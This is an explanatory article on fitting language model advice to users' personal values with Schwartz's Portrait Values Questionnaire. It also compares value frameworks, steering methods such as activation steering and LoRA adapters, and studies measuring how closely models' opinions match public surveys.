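# Whose Values a Language Model Should Represent: Personalising Outputs with Psychological Value Questionnaires

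## Personal values, how they are measured, and how a model can be fitted to them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give advice on questions where the right answer depends on who is asking. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each ask a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a start-up that may fail within a year, and both describe the same salary, savings and offer. Ruth cares most about safety and a steady life, so advice to join the start-up would serve her badly, while Daniel wants novelty and success and would be badly served by advice to stay. They differ in their personal values, which are broad goals, such as security or achievement, that people rank differently and use to guide their choices.

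Some researchers propose measuring those goals with a questionnaire that psychologists already use and adjusting the model's answers to fit the result. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built and tested such a system at the University of Michigan, which they describe in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*.

Requests like Ruth's are a small share of what people type into chatbots, but there are still a great many of them. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, drew a million conversations at random from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 conversations, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Work and career made up 26% of these, just behind health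 and wellness at 27%. The figures cover only Claude's users and rely on automated grading.

Many requests for guidance don't involve values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that a quarter of the personal advice requests among them involved a conflict between values.

### Values, preferences, opinions and traits

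A preference is a liking for one option over another. Ruth may prefer short answers to long ones, or an office to her kitchen table. An opinion, which psychologists tend to call an "attitude", is a view about a particular thing, such as whether the state should subsidise start-ups. Shalom Schwartz, the Israeli psychologist whose theory dominates current research on values, separates values from attitudes by their scope. In *Basic Human Values*, he writes that attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, whereas values are abstract goals that apply across them and that each person ranks by importance.

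People's values influence their opinions. Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 respondents rated their agreement with the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to conformity and tradition agreed less, while those who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism agreed more. A ranking of someone's values therefore gives some information about their opinions, but it doesn't determine them, since two people with the same ranking may hold different beliefs about what a policy would do.

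As Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress, Schwartz's theory describes only how people's priorities differ and treats no value as good or bad in itself. It contains no moral judgements about which acts are right or wrong. Someone who ranks power above kindness has an unusual profile, but the theory gives no grounds for calling that profile wrong. A questionnaire can therefore establish that a user ranks power first, but whether a model ought to help that user pursue it is a separate ethical question.

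Values are easiest to confuse with personality traits, which are lasting tendencies to think, feel or act in a certain way. The standard set is the Big Five:

- openness to experience (curiosity, creativity);
- conscientiousness (impulse control, work towards goals);
- extraversion (energy, assertiveness);
- agreeableness (helping and cooperating);
- emotional stability (being slow to distress), which some questionnaires score in reverse as neuroticism.

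Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, use creativity to explain the difference between traits and values. People are called creative only if they do creative things, whereas someone who values creativity thinks it important and would like to be creative, but may never act on it.

Their meta-analysis pooled 60 studies that measured both traits and values. Agreeableness correlated with benevolence, the value of caring for people close to one, at 0.61 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Openness to experience correlated with self-direction at 0.52. Most of the other links were weaker, and even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in one measure unaccounted for by the other. The difference between traits and values matters for advice. Daniel may long for adventure but have spent ten years in the same job. His traits would better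 predict what he will do next, but he is asking what he should do, and his values bear on that more directly.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz starts from three needs that every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the group's need to survive. In his account, values are the goals by which people represent these needs to themselves, so he expects people everywhere to recognise the same values. Psychologists had catalogued values before him, and rival frameworks exist today, but he added an account of how the values relate to each other.

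He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one act can serve both. Achievement sits beside power because seeking success tends to strengthen a person's authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Stimulation sits across from tradition because pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs. The values form four higher-order groups on two axes. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) to self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The start-up job lies on the axis between openness and conservation, and no single recommendation can fully satisfy both ends.

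The circle is also a continuum, like a colour wheel, and where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz first divided it into ten values, in 1992. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided it into nineteen because the broader values obscured differences. For example, the ten-value version counts both concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety as "security". In research from Italy, Spain and Germany that the 2012 paper cites, concern for society's stability strongly predicted a belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

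The rows below follow the circle round, so the last row is a neighbour of the first.

| Higher-order group | Original value and its goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Border of openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure | Hedonism |
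| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance over people; power through resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | No separate value | Face: keeping up one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Tradition: respect for custom and religion | Tradition |
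| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conformity to rules; avoidance of upsetting people |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | No separate value | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: welfare of people close to one | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for equality and justice; protection of nature; tolerance |

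Evidence for the circle comes from many cultures. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) analysed questionnaires from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and in the pooled data all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. Most groups also fitted the pattern well individually, though Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on one of its two dimensions. The analysis cleanly separated the self-enhancement values of achievement, dominance and resources in only about half of the groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found the same nineteen values and four groups of values in the answers of 9,590 people in China.

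Schwartz also claims that values are trans-situational, meaning they hold across the settings of a person's life, such as work, family and politics. But in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), he allows that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can reword the scales' instructions to measure values at work or within the family.

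### The questionnaire and its scoring

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values indirectly, without mentioning the word "values". Its current version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Each item is one sentence about an imaginary person, along the lines of "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Four of the six options express some degree of similarity, because most people find most values at least somewhat appealing and finer distinctions are needed among those answers. Schwartz chose the indirect approach because he thinks people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else. Nine in ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes.

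Scoring takes two steps. The scorer first averages the three ratings for each value. If Ruth gives the personal security items 5, 5 and 6, her raw score for personal security is 5.3. If she gives the items on wealth and resources 2, 3 and 3, her raw score there is 2.7. The scorer then works out her average over all the values, say 4.2, and subtracts it from each raw score:

centred score = raw score for the value − the person's own mean

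Ruth's personal security becomes 5.3 − 4.2 = +1.1, and her power through resources becomes 2.7 − 4.2 = −1.5. Her nineteen centred scores make up her value profile. A person's centred scores always sum to zero, so nobody can score high on every value.

Words are more useful to a language model than decimals, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh converted the scores into verbal labels for one of their prompts. A score above 1.0 became "strongly prioritizes", a score between 0.5 and 1.0 became "moderately prioritizes", and a score within 0.5 of zero became "near average", with two matching labels for scores below -0.5. Ruth's labels would be "strongly prioritizes" for personal security and "much lower priority" for resources.

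Only one of those two labels sets Ruth apart from other people. Schwartz and Cieciuch report average centred scores for 49 groups, and the middle group's average for power through resources is −1.3, so Ruth's −1.5 is close to what most people give. The middle group's average for personal security is only +0.3, so her +1.1 is more unusual. Centring compares a person's values with each other, not with other people's, so a model that treats "much lower priority" as a striking fact about Ruth is misinterpreting the label.

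Three items per value are also rather few for judging one individual. If Ruth had answered 4 instead of one of her 5s, her security score would have dropped to about +0.8 and her label from "strongly" to "moderately". Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, to measure how consistent a scale's items are with one another. Schwartz and Cieciuch set a lenient threshold of 0.60 for these short scales. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed it in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but personal security, the value closest to Ruth's worry, passed in 16 and humility in 4. The four higher-order values had alphas above 0.70 in all 49 groups, so a system that needs to measure one person reliably might do better to use them.

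Subtracting the mean, or centring, corrects for differences in how people use rating scales, such as some people's tendency to agree with nearly everything. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents a shorter survey version of the questionnaire, recommends centring for this reason whenever researchers compare people's priorities. Centring also has a theoretical basis. Choices involve trade-offs, so the importance Ruth gives to security relative to her other goals should predict her decision.

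Subtracting each person's mean removes information about how highly they rate values overall. If Ines rates every value exactly one point lower than Ruth does, her raw scores are 4.3 for personal security and 1.7 for resources, and her mean is 3.2. Her centred scores are then +1.1 and −1.5, the same as Ruth's. This match is correct if Ines is just a cautious rater, but she may care less about all the values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the mean can be meaningful, and that people who rate many values highly may be more "value-guided" in general.

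Whether scores are centred affects the results. Borg and Bardi point out that in the meta-analysis by Parks-Leduc and colleagues, the correlation between power and agreeableness is −0.57 in studies with centred scores and −0.25 in studies without. Centring seems right for ranking Ruth's goals against each other. But it removes her raw mean, which would be worth keeping for deciding how much weight a model should give those goals.

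### How a model gets its default values, and how to change them

Ordinary training produces a model that advises Ruth and Daniel in the same way. A developer takes a model that has learned to continue text, collects pairs of candidate answers to the same question, and has human raters, or another model, mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers get a higher predicted reward. The reward depends on the question and the answer, not on who is asking. If 60% of raters prefer the cautious reply to the job question, that reply gets the higher reward, and training pushes the model towards caution for everyone, including users who agree with the other 40%. The result is a set of default values, the priorities a model expresses when nobody has asked it for any. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think this works well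 for factual questions, where people broadly agree on what a good answer is, and poorly for career or lifestyle advice.

Steering means changing which values a model's answers express. The easiest way to do it is through the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. For Ruth, the prompt might state that she cares strongly about personal security and little about wealth, define both terms, and instruct the model to fit its recommendation to these values. This doesn't change the model itself, so it works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. But the model's trained defaults remain and work against the instruction.

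Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it generates text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran a model on pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one expressing a given value and one not, and computed the main direction in which the activations differed. That direction is the value's steering vector. During generation, the program adds the vector to the activations at chosen layers, replacing h with h + αv, where h is the activations, v is the vector and α sets the strength of the steering. To steer towards two values at once, the program adds both vectors. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that with more than two, each vector's effect tended to weaken and the text risked becoming less coherent. The method requires access to the model's internals, so in practice it needs an open model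 or the cooperation of the company that owns the model.

The remaining option is to train a small add-on to the model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original model and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each of the selected weight matrices. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of the size Poole and Jahanbakhsh used adds only about 131,000. They trained one adapter per value by direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other without using a reward model. The preferred answer was the one that expressed the value. Adapters, like steering vectors, can be added together, on the assumption that their effects also add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that two values in tension might partly cancel out, which is a realistic possibility for someone torn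 over a job offer.

### Population, group or individual

All of these techniques leave open whose values to aim for. Population-level representation fits a model's answers to a whole population, such as the adults of one country. If surveys showed that six in ten people would stay in the secure job, the model might recommend staying in about six in ten conversations, or present both views in that proportion. It would still treat Ruth and Daniel the same way, but the balance between the views would come from the public instead of the developer's raters.

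Group-level representation sorts users into categories, typically by age, gender, ethnicity or political affiliation, and answers each user according to their category. It needs little information, much of which a service may already hold. But it treats the members of a group as alike. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are both 34, white and vote for the same party, so gender is the only one of these categories that separates them. If Ruth then gets cautious advice because she is a woman, the system has stereotyped her, and the advice suits her only by luck. A woman of the same age, ethnicity and party but with Daniel's priorities would get the same advice, and it would be wrong for her.

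Individual-level representation fits a model's answers to one person, and a PVQ profile is only one way of doing this. Other systems use a person's stated preferences on a topic, examples of their past behaviour, or their writing style. Poole and Jahanbakhsh object that such signals show how somebody acts in particular interactions and may not carry over to new ones, whereas a value profile should still apply to a dilemma the user has never faced. That argument depends heavily on values being trans-situational. If Ruth wants safety at home and excitement at work, a questionnaire that names no setting will blend the two, and the model will recommend that she keep the secure job.

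## Which value framework to use: studies that compare them

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their system on Schwartz's nineteen values because earlier research had validated the theory across cultures and shown that the values predict behaviour. Ruth's profile would have looked quite different under another framework.

A framework for guiding advice has to cover the values people actually hold and represent conflicts between them. Ruth needs advice because the secure job and the start-up serve different goals. Someone must also be able to measure the values in one person, and a program must be able to recognise them in text so that people can check at scale whether an answer expresses them. Finally, the scores should predict something outside the questionnaire, such as what people do. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect advice based on them to suit anyone.

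*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the instruments that researchers use in different countries, found Schwartz's theory in 34 articles and Moral Foundations Theory in 10. This popularity doesn't show that Schwartz's theory is the better choice. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, suspect that some frameworks get more use partly because more labelled data exist for them.

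### Moral foundations, Rokeach, Hofstede and the Big Five

Moral Foundations Theory traces moral judgements to five intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some later versions add liberty, and *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a revision that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites large studies that link people's scores on the foundations to their political ideology. These scores might well help a model advise somebody who is wondering whether to report a dishonest colleague.

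Ruth's question about the start-up is hardly a moral one, though, and no foundation corresponds to novelty, success, pleasure or personal safety. The theory also has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle. It doesn't imply that a person who cares a lot about loyalty will care less about fairness, so a model couldn't use it to work out what someone gives up by choosing one over the other.

In Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, respondents rank 36 values, such as "equality" and "obedient", by their importance as guiding principles. Ranking forces trade-offs because moving one value up pushes another down. Rokeach had no theory of which values conflict, and Schwartz started from that gap. He and Wolfgang Bilsky reanalysed Rokeach's data and found that the items fell into seven groups arranged in a circle (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013, *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*). Schwartz then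 refined and extended that list, so his framework already contains much of Rokeach's.

Geert Hofstede derived his dimensions from surveys of employees at IBM. There are now six: power distance (how far people accept inequality), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. They describe national cultures, and Hofstede argued that they appear only when comparing countries, not individuals. Other researchers disagree and have written a version for individuals. If Hofstede is right, his framework can at most give Ruth her country's average, which would be the same for Daniel.

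The Big Five are easy to measure, but they are traits, not goals. Someone can score high on all five, which gives a model no ranking to work with. *Rethinking vegetarianism* notes that extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism don't correspond closely to anything in Schwartz's model.

### Seven value models and 271 students

Few studies have tested value models against each other on the same people. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) gave 271 psychology undergraduates seven instruments. Three were the 57-item PVQ, Rokeach's survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. The others were the Study of Values, which classifies people into six types, such as the economic and the religious person; Ronald Inglehart's items, which contrast materialism with postmaterialism; Valdiney Gouveia's Basic Value Survey, which covers six values with 18 items;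 and a task measuring "social value orientation", in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger.

The students also reported how often they had helped others, how their mental health had been over the past few weeks, and how often they did things like turning off unused lights.

The researchers excluded four of the seven instruments from the comparison. Hofstede's questionnaire and the Study of Values had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was at most 0.29 and 0.26, respectively), and the two parts of Inglehart's measure correlated at only 0.36. The scores from Rokeach's survey were too interdependent for the analysis. For the remaining three instruments, the table shows the share of the differences between students that each accounted for on its own, adjusted for the number of values in it.

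| Outcome, as students reported it | PVQ (19 values) | Basic Value Survey (6 values) | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% (not significant) | under 1% |
| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Adding the PVQ to either of the other two instruments always improved the prediction, but adding them to the PVQ mostly didn't. When Hanel and colleagues kept only the values that individually correlated with an outcome, the other two instruments did contribute a little.

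This is decent evidence that the PVQ predicts more than two of its competitors do, but not that it beats Rokeach's or Hofstede's questionnaires, which were dropped before the comparison. The sample was narrow, since 212 of the 236 students in the main analysis were women, with an average age of 20. The PVQ also had a built-in advantage in predicting environmental behaviour. Its highest correlation, 0.48, was between that behaviour and a value it measures with items such as "It is important to her to care for nature".

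Earlier comparisons were less favourable to Schwartz. Hanel and colleagues cite one in which Gouveia's values correlated slightly more strongly with behaviour, and another in which Inglehart's measure, despite its poor reliability, more consistently predicted outcomes such as church attendance and life satisfaction. The points task may add so little because it partly overlaps with what Schwartz's questionnaire measures. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) found that, among 1,655 students, those who divided points evenly gave more weight to benevolence, universalism and conformity, while those who favoured themselves gave more to hedonism, achievement and power.

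### Can the PVQ tell neighbouring values apart?

Nineteen values are more useful than four only if the questionnaire can distinguish them. It often failed to distinguish the ten values in the earlier list. Eldad Davidov and his colleagues analysed the 21-item version in the European Social Survey and found that six of the ten values merged into three pairs: universalism with benevolence, conformity with tradition, and power with achievement. Some estimated correlations between neighbouring values were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and means something is wrong with the model of the data.

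Davidov's team merged each pair, leaving seven values. But merging loses information an adviser would want, because a person who hopes to excel at her work would get the same score as one who likes giving orders. Even the seven merged values didn't allow safe comparisons of national averages, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. This makes it harder to judge whether Ruth's score is unusual, though it matters little for ranking her own goals.

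Saris and colleagues blame the choice of items rather than the theory. Schwartz had picked items to cover every aspect of each broad value, so the items for one value sometimes had little in common. One of the three power items in the 40-item PVQ describes a man who wants to be rich, but wealth can be a sign of success as well as a source of power. *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues, 2012) found that this item partly measured achievement in a national sample of 1,966 German speakers.

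Saris and colleagues separated 15 narrower values using the 40-item questionnaire. Beierlein and colleagues separated 11 using items from a new version, but only by measuring one aspect of each value.

Schwartz, who co-wrote both papers, also replies that items near a boundary on a continuum are bound to mix. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it weakens the case for using fine distinctions in a profile. If the line between two neighbouring values is arbitrary, a model shouldn't treat a small difference between Ruth's scores on them as a fact about her.

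The refined theory of 2012 addressed the criticism by giving wealth and dominance over people separate scores, though the self-enhancement values are still hard to distinguish in many cultural groups. Chen and colleagues also had a language model check the wording of the older 40-item version of the questionnaire. The model linked 17 of the 40 items to more than one value, compared with 4 of the 30 items in the Moral Foundations questionnaire. The theory predicts some of this overlap, however. In their example, the model also linked an item about curiosity, written to measure self-direction, to stimulation, the neighbouring value on the theory's circle.

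The German sociologist Helmut Klages poses a deeper challenge because his model does not arrange values in a circle. It has three dimensions (security and convention, creativity and engagement, hedonism and materialism), and a person can score high on all of them. Klages thought that people who combined duty with self-development coped especially well with modern life. Centred PVQ scores would make such a person appear to have no strong priorities.

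### Recognising values in text

Language models can label values in writing, but not very reliably, and neither Schwartz's values nor the moral foundations have a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both now well behind the best models, on 16 labelled datasets. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. The best result on American arguments labelled with Schwartz's values was 0.44. On Reddit comments labelled with moral foundations, asking about all the foundations in a single prompt doubled the score for authority, but only to 0.43. Results varied greatly by dataset, and on one collection of model-written answers the same method got 87% of the Schwartz labels right. Labelled text has been available for Moral Foundations Theory for much longer, but *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) observes that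 most of those resources cover broad moral themes, not fine distinctions between values.

Schwartz's values also seem to fit the writing of models better than the writing of people. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected morals that people and language models had drawn from stories, and used two other models to label them with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model-written ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The two labellers disagree too much to establish what share of human morals Schwartz's values miss. But both found morals that matched none of the values much more often among the human ones, so a framework that describes a model's output well may still leave out things that people care about.

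### Which framework describes a language model?

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed a way to score values from free text, called Generative Psychometrics for Values. The program cuts a text into segments, and a language model turns each segment into short statements that reveal what the writer cares about, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam". A second model, which the researchers trained for the purpose, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes it. For a relevant value, the score is

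w = p(support) − p(oppose)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each judgement. Averaging over all of a writer's statements gives the writer's score for that value. Because the second model accepts any value by name, the same text can be scored under any theory.

On 200 questionnaire items for values outside its training data, the second model judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5%. The evidence that it measures people's values is weaker. Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs and compared the results with an established method that counts value-related words. For the four higher-order values, the two methods' scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09, which is almost no agreement. These correlations don't support the new method, although word counting is crude and would find a desire for power in a story about handing in lost money.

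The researchers then scored 17 language models under four theories: Schwartz's ten values, Hofstede's six dimensions, a general inventory of life values, and a scale for the need for closure (roughly, discomfort with ambiguity). They used each set of scores to predict which of two models was safer according to a benchmark of harmful requests. Predictions from Hofstede's dimensions were right 86% of the time, compared with 73% for Schwartz's values, 72% for the life-values inventory, 57% for the need for closure and 50% for guessing. They concluded that Schwartz's system may not be the best choice for research on language models.

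That conclusion rests on very few models. Each run trained a classifier on nine models and tested it on four, which makes only six pairs. The team averaged over 30 random splits, but accuracy varied from split to split by about 14 points either way for Hofstede and 16 for Schwartz. Giving the classifier both sets of scores lowered its accuracy to 76%. Extra information shouldn't lower accuracy, so nine models were probably too few to train on, which would put Schwartz's theory, with ten values, at a disadvantage against Hofstede's, with six.

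A follow-up from the same group fits that explanation. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the safety test with Schwartz's four higher-order values and got 81%, compared with 74% with his ten basic values.

Their main aim was to replace human frameworks with one made for language models. They extracted value-laden statements from large collections of model-written text, had a model name the value behind each, and removed near-duplicates. They then scored 33 models on the remaining values, prompting each model in 21 ways to take on particular values. Grouping the values that rose and fell together gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These predicted safety 87% of the time.

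The five factors also fitted the models' scores better than Schwartz's values did, but the fit was still poor. On an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90, the new system reached 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order values 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. The method also favoured the new system, because Ye and colleagues tested Schwartz's system by sorting their own list of values into his categories by similarity of meaning.

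These studies don't show a developer how to describe Ruth. Hofstede's dimensions did best with language models in the first study but could not be measured reliably in the Cardiff students. The five factors have a similar limitation. Rationality, which covers objectivity, neutrality and logic, is sensible to measure in a chatbot, but Ruth would hardly weigh it against a steady income. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, catalogues 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations. That list could help a developer check a model's default values, but people's own priorities may be quite different.

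### Fixed frameworks or people's own words

Instead of a short fixed list of values, a developer could use a large dataset such as ValuePrism, which contains 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations described by people. A list like this can cover what is at stake in almost any dilemma, including details that no general theory mentions. But its entries are tied to situations, so it might show that loyalty to an employer matters in Ruth's decision without measuring how much loyalty matters to her. It is also limited to what GPT-4 generated.

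Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, let users choose which values to use. They pooled 145 values from six sources, including Rokeach, Hofstede and studies of social media, discarded those that a program couldn't detect in a single post, and merged those that tended to occur together, leaving 78. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each chosen value, from 0 to 2, and a browser extension reordered the user's feed on X by the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. In a sample checked against human labels, the model was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time.

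In an experiment with 257 users, 44 had the full library and the rest had only one of its six sources. Afterwards, 84 of the single-source users named something they had missed, and 55 of those requests (65.5%) had a counterpart in the full library. Single-source users gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those with the full library gave it 0.07 and seemed to prefer more specific values such as compassion or broad-mindedness. Perhaps the single-source users had used "equality" as a substitute for the more specific values they meant.

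This is good evidence that people notice when a list lacks their values, but it doesn't count directly against Schwartz's framework, which wasn't one of the six. Users wanted the accumulation of wealth, which is on Schwartz's circle but was missing from even the full library. They also wanted identity-related values, such as "queerness", which neither the library nor his circle names. The library also mixes personal goals with features of a feed ("Spam, Reposts, Bots" is one of its values). Users can turn up every value at once, which is harmless when sorting posts, but advice on a job offer has to favour one option. Jahanbakhsh, who co-wrote the Alexandria paper, later used Schwartz's theory for the Michigan advice system, which focuses on conflicts between values.

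Another approach is to interview people. In *What are human values*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model ask a representative sample of 500 Americans about their values in particular contexts, including advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. Unlike a PVQ score, an interview like this can show whether Ruth takes security to mean a pension, a permanent contract or staying near her parents.

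People's descriptions of their goals in their own words are hard to compare on a common scale. If Ruth speaks of "being there for my family" and Daniel of "not letting people down", somebody has to decide whether these are the same value and which of the two holds it more strongly. Their answers about one dilemma also may not apply to the next. A fixed framework settles these questions in advance, but it forces everyone's goals into the same categories. For Ruth, it probably makes sense to start with the scores, which show roughly where her priorities conflict, and then ask her what the top one means in this decision. A short profile in her own words could include both the scores and her answer.

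## Fitting one model to a population: opinion surveys and public input

A developer could fit the model to the public's views instead of measuring Ruth's. The first step would be to find out how much the model's answers already differ from the public's. Opinion polls make this fairly easy, because pollsters have put the same questions to thousands of people.

### Comparing models with the public

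Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave to every answer option and compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

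Their score takes the order of the options into account. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many options along, to turn one distribution into the other:

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. Suppose everybody in a poll says that job security matters to them "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks the last option is three steps away and scores 0. The final score is the average over all the questions.

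No model's answers closely matched the public's. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change, and each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. Training on human feedback seemed to make OpenAI's models match people less well. Its base model davinci, which had only learned to continue text, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.72 with liberals. It leaned towards liberals, but it was further than davinci from all five groups. Much of this is probably because its answers varied less. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and people are rarely that unanimous.

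Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

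The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the countries they most resembled. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian didn't make the model's answers most similar to Russians' answers. Asking the model how a Russian would reply did, but it also produced caricatures. When asked this way, the model gave a 74% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians had chosen.

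### Where current models stand

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still don't answer like the public. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on eight policy questions from two Korean national surveys, each reduced to a choice between two positions. With no information about who was answering, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave answers that were 41 percentage points from the public's on average. On one question about the low birth rate, it always chose a position that 61% of Koreans held, and on another it never chose a position that 56% held. When the models were given detailed Korean personas to play, they were still 23 to 31 points off.

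Some of the 41-point gap arises because the researchers had the model give its most probable answer each time, which turns a slight preference into near-unanimity. But that can't explain all of it, because the gap with personas was 31 points whether or not they let the answers vary.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted answers from 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then compared the two groups. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap, measured as a squared distance, came from a difference in average values, and the rest came from the models' narrower spread. Most leading commercial models were closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that makes up about one in ten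 respondents.

If that carries over to advice, these models' default values suit Daniel better than Ruth. But the result depends on how well general survey questions translate into Schwartz scores, and on treating one model's repeated answers as if they came from a population. The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51, while the typical distance between people was 0.53.

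A model that doesn't answer like the public may still estimate public opinion accurately. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions on economic matters to compare two methods. In the first, a model answered each question many times as an individual respondent. In the second, it estimated what share of people would choose each option. The table shows how much of the probability was on the wrong options, averaged over the US public and six groups within it.

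| Model | Answering as respondents | Estimating the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, base model | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 32B, after chat training | 43% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 14% |
| Spreading probability evenly over the options | 27% | 27% |

The two other pairs of models showed the same loss when answering as respondents, though chat training slightly worsened one pair's estimates on this measure. Base models did no better than an even spread here, but they clearly beat it on one that gives credit for near misses. In Ruth's case, a chatbot might therefore estimate fairly accurately how many people would keep the secure job, yet recommend the same choice in almost every conversation.

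### How reliable the survey tests are

The same model's answers can look close to a country's or very far from them, depending on how researchers run the test. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models. He rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's. This difference is 0.009 to 0.024 between two Western countries and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Mistral's difference from the United States was 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled many answers, but 0.188 when he took only its most probable answer.

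Even the good result was partly misleading, because a model can match the public on each question while combining its answers in ways that people don't. People's answers to different questions are related, so those who worry about social justice often worry about the environment too. Libovický compared these patterns and found that Mistral's differed from Americans' much more than those of any two countries he checked differed from each other.

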